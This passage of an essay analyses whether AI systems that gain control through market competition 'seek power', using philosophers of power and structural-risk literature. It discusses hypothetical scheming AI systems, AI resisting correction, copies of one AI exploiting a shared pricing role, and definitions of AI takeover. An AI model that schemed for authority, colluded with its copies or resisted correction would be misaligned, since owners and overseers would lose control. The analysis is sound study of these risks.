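Competition doesn't meet the planning standard, because it predicts nothing. It doesn't meet the function standard either, because there is no population of competitions in which some leave more copies than others. Some of its rules could meet that standard, though. If one country attracts companies by relaxing its laws and others copy it, the lax laws exist partly because they attract companies. Under the as-if standard, if competition "wanted" AI in charge, we would expect human staff to disappear from every trade. If we assume only that whatever wins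 orders spreads, which involves no goal, we would expect human staff to survive wherever customers insist on dealing with people. Okasha is likewise more doubtful about treating natural selection as an agent than about treating animals as agents, partly because selection doesn't reliably push a population towards any one thing.

Competition most resembles power-seeking in how it recovers from setbacks. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers. The Bitcoin network recovers in a similar way. Turchin and Denkenberger write in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that the network in a sense pays people to build its infrastructure, because it rewards whoever supplies the computing power that processes its transactions. When China shut down this business in 2021, the network lost about half its computing power. Nobody was in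 charge of replacing it, but the network's rules made the rewards easier to win as suppliers left. Computing power was back near its old level by around the end of the year, with many of the machines in other countries.

But those rules keep transactions flowing at a steady rate and don't set a target for computing power. If the price of Bitcoin collapsed for good, suppliers of computing power would leave and the rules wouldn't bring them back. Competition between companies is limited in the same way. It recovers after one company drops out, but a law that applied to every company could take authority away from AI systems for as long as governments enforced it. If companies then got the law repealed by lobbying, the companies would be the ones seeking power.

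The table gives the verdicts for all the cases.

| | Planning | Function | As-if | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's scheming system | Yes | Not if it is the first of its kind | Yes | Yes |
| Alder's truthful system | No | No | No | No |
| Pricing program that asks to sign contracts | No | Yes, if companies copy it because of that | No | No |
| Liver fluke | No | Yes, but only for control of an ant | Only in its usual surroundings | No |
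| Company that votes for market share | Yes, for itself | Often | Yes | Usually |
| Competitive process | No | No | No | Until a rule binds every company |

Planning is the best standard for "seeking", because people can't deal with a planner simply by finding out which trick it uses. It also fits Carlsmith's worry that a system might resist correction. By that standard, the AI systems in selection-driven control need not seek power, although the institutions that use them generally do.

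### Power and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry separated getting what one wants from having the power to get it, in "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980). In his terms, a person's *success* is the probability that they get the outcome they want. Their *luck* is the probability that they would get it without trying, and their *decisiveness* is the difference that trying makes:

success = luck + decisiveness

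Suppose a committee of three decides by majority. Two members each toss a coin to decide their vote, and another toss settles any tie. If the third member doesn't vote, she gets her way half the time. If she votes, she gets her way three-quarters of the time, because she loses only when both of the others vote against her. Her luck is therefore ½, and her decisiveness, the increase from voting, is ¼.

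Barry's formula can help with cases the two tests leave unclear, where an AI system schemes and competition also favours giving it authority. Suppose a harmless system has a 90% chance of ending up in control of prices in an industry where speed is decisive, and a scheming one 95%. In an industry where speed hardly matters, the figures might be 10% and 70%. The scheming system tries equally hard in both, but its efforts add 5 percentage points in the first industry and 60 in the second. Calling the first case a seizure would be misleading, even though the system did seek power.

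Keith Dowding, another political theorist, used the term *systematic luck* for the luck of people who regularly get what they want without trying because of their position in society. His main example was the owners of capital. Governments need investment to provide jobs and tax revenue, so they look after investors' interests even when no investor asks them to. AI systems in selection-driven control would be similarly lucky, since whichever capable system did the job would end up with the authority. The replacement test detects this kind of luck because the replacement would be as lucky as the original.

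AI systems that gained authority without seeking it would still have that authority, just as a lottery winner can buy as much as someone who earned the same sum. Their authority would also be no safer if their aims later changed.

### Power or only a role

Authority over decisions doesn't necessarily amount to power. Traffic lights determine who crosses a junction first, but we don't usually think they have power over drivers. They have a role that someone else designed, and they can't use it for anything else.

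In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss argued that power is an ability, distinct from both its use and the resources that provide it. A millionaire who never spends anything can still buy a house. On this view, the restraint of Alder's truthful system doesn't show that it lacks power. Morriss also distinguished what someone could do in suitable conditions from what they can do in their actual conditions. A strong swimmer in the middle of a desert can swim in the first sense but not the second.

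In the second sense, Alder's system may have little power. Suppose a job costs £80 to carry out and a rival has offered to do it for £100. The system would lose the job if it quoted more than £100 and lose money if it quoted less than £80, so in practice it can only choose a price between the two. The owners would have the same range if they set the price themselves. Competition has taken the decision away from them, but the system has gained little control over the price.

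Selection-driven control could therefore be full AI control, with AI systems making the decisions and nobody able to reverse them, even though no AI system has much power. This seems to be what Critch has in mind when he describes a process that nobody steers. People could still run out of farmland under such a process.

An AI system's role can grow into power if the institution widens it. Hendrycks expects companies to start with detailed instructions, then stop checking the system's work after months without a mistake, and then set vague goals such as running a whole marketing campaign. A system with a goal like that might need access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the authority to hire and fire, all of which would be useful for almost any purpose.

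A system's role can also grow into power if many competitors use it. If both Alder and its rival relied on one program, it could quote £120 for both of them, and the customer would have nowhere cheaper to go. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its software, which recommended rents to competing landlords, helped them avoid competing. RealPage denied wrongdoing. Any power in that case belonged to the company and the landlords, since the software had no aims. But copies of a system with aims could use the same position for themselves, even if each copy had only a £20 range when it acted alone.

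### What the label changes

AI companies test their models for signs of power-seeking, and Alder's truthful system would pass every such test. If "power-seeking" means only planning to gain power, a company could truthfully report that its models don't seek power while its customers lose control of their businesses to those models.

Widening the term to close this gap, as Hendrycks partly does by calling an AI system's behaviour selfish whether or not there is any intention behind it, has two problems. Developers can't train power-seeking out of a system that has no such trait, and evidence would become harder to interpret. If selection-driven control counted as power-seeking, Census figures on how many firms use AI would be evidence that AI systems seek power, and someone who had read about the blackmail experiments could easily think those figures were much more alarming than they are.

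Some safety researchers avoid the difficulty by defining a takeover by its result. They say one has happened when AI systems with undesirable goals make the most important decisions, however the systems came to make them. The production web then counts as a takeover, but a world run by faithful systems that nobody can overrule does not, because there is nothing wrong with the systems' goals. This definition also doesn't help anyone decide whether to fix the AI systems or the competition.

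Sorting scenarios by agency is supposed to help with that decision. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* distinguishes four scenarios, based on whether very advanced AI consists of agents by default and whether it seeks power by default. It suggests strategies for each, such as not building the technology. Competition could transfer control in any of the four, so a reader who used only this scheme could prepare for the right scenario and still overlook the danger of losing control through competition.

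Turchin and Denkenberger classify catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and who or what has agency, because they think the location of agency shows whether prevention should target scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. Their categories include human agency, AI agency, interactions between many agents, and no agency. They describe the economy that runs without people, an example they take from Alexander, in two ways. Their table lists it under interactions between many agents, but their text calls it a "non-agential" superintelligence. Both descriptions have some merit, since a market contains many agents but is not itself an agent. The table's classification is more useful for choosing a remedy, because they say that people can prevent harmful interactions between many agents with measures that affect all of society, but not by regulating any one agent.

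Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed adding a *structural* perspective to the usual division of risks into misuse and accidents. People concerned about misuse or accidents ask how to stop a malicious person or make an engineer more careful. From the structural perspective, changing one agent's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same, so it makes more sense to ask what conditions made the harm likely than what triggered it. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors.

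Their question resembles the replacement test, but it concerns one agent rather than every AI system. If a thousand AI systems were all scheming, replacing one would hardly reduce the danger, so the risk would be structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion. Replacing all of them would remove the danger, so by the replacement test it would be a seizure. A structural risk can therefore involve power-seeking.

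*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, accepts that such overlaps will occur. It recommends treating structure mainly as a perspective applicable to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the danger from AI is structural, but one can still ask how far better incentives would reduce a particular risk. Chin goes further and replaces single categories with seven scales for describing each risk, including intent and the number of agents. He lists intent as "variable" for sudden loss of control, since the AI would only have to be competent enough to carry out a plan that ends in catastrophe. Such flexible approaches are less useful to regulators, who have to write rules for somebody in particular.

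A label can also affect who gets the blame. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes even though they call them accidents, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault. A board that had stopped checking its software could use the word to avoid blame.

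But a board can be at fault without having sought the result. A comment on the *Clarifications* post lists the finer distinctions lawyers draw between intent, *oblique intent* (knowing that a side effect would follow), recklessness, negligence and accident. The directors in Critch's story didn't want to lose control of their company, but they told their automated chief executive to go ahead after it warned them. A court could find that reckless without deciding whether anything in the story had sought power.
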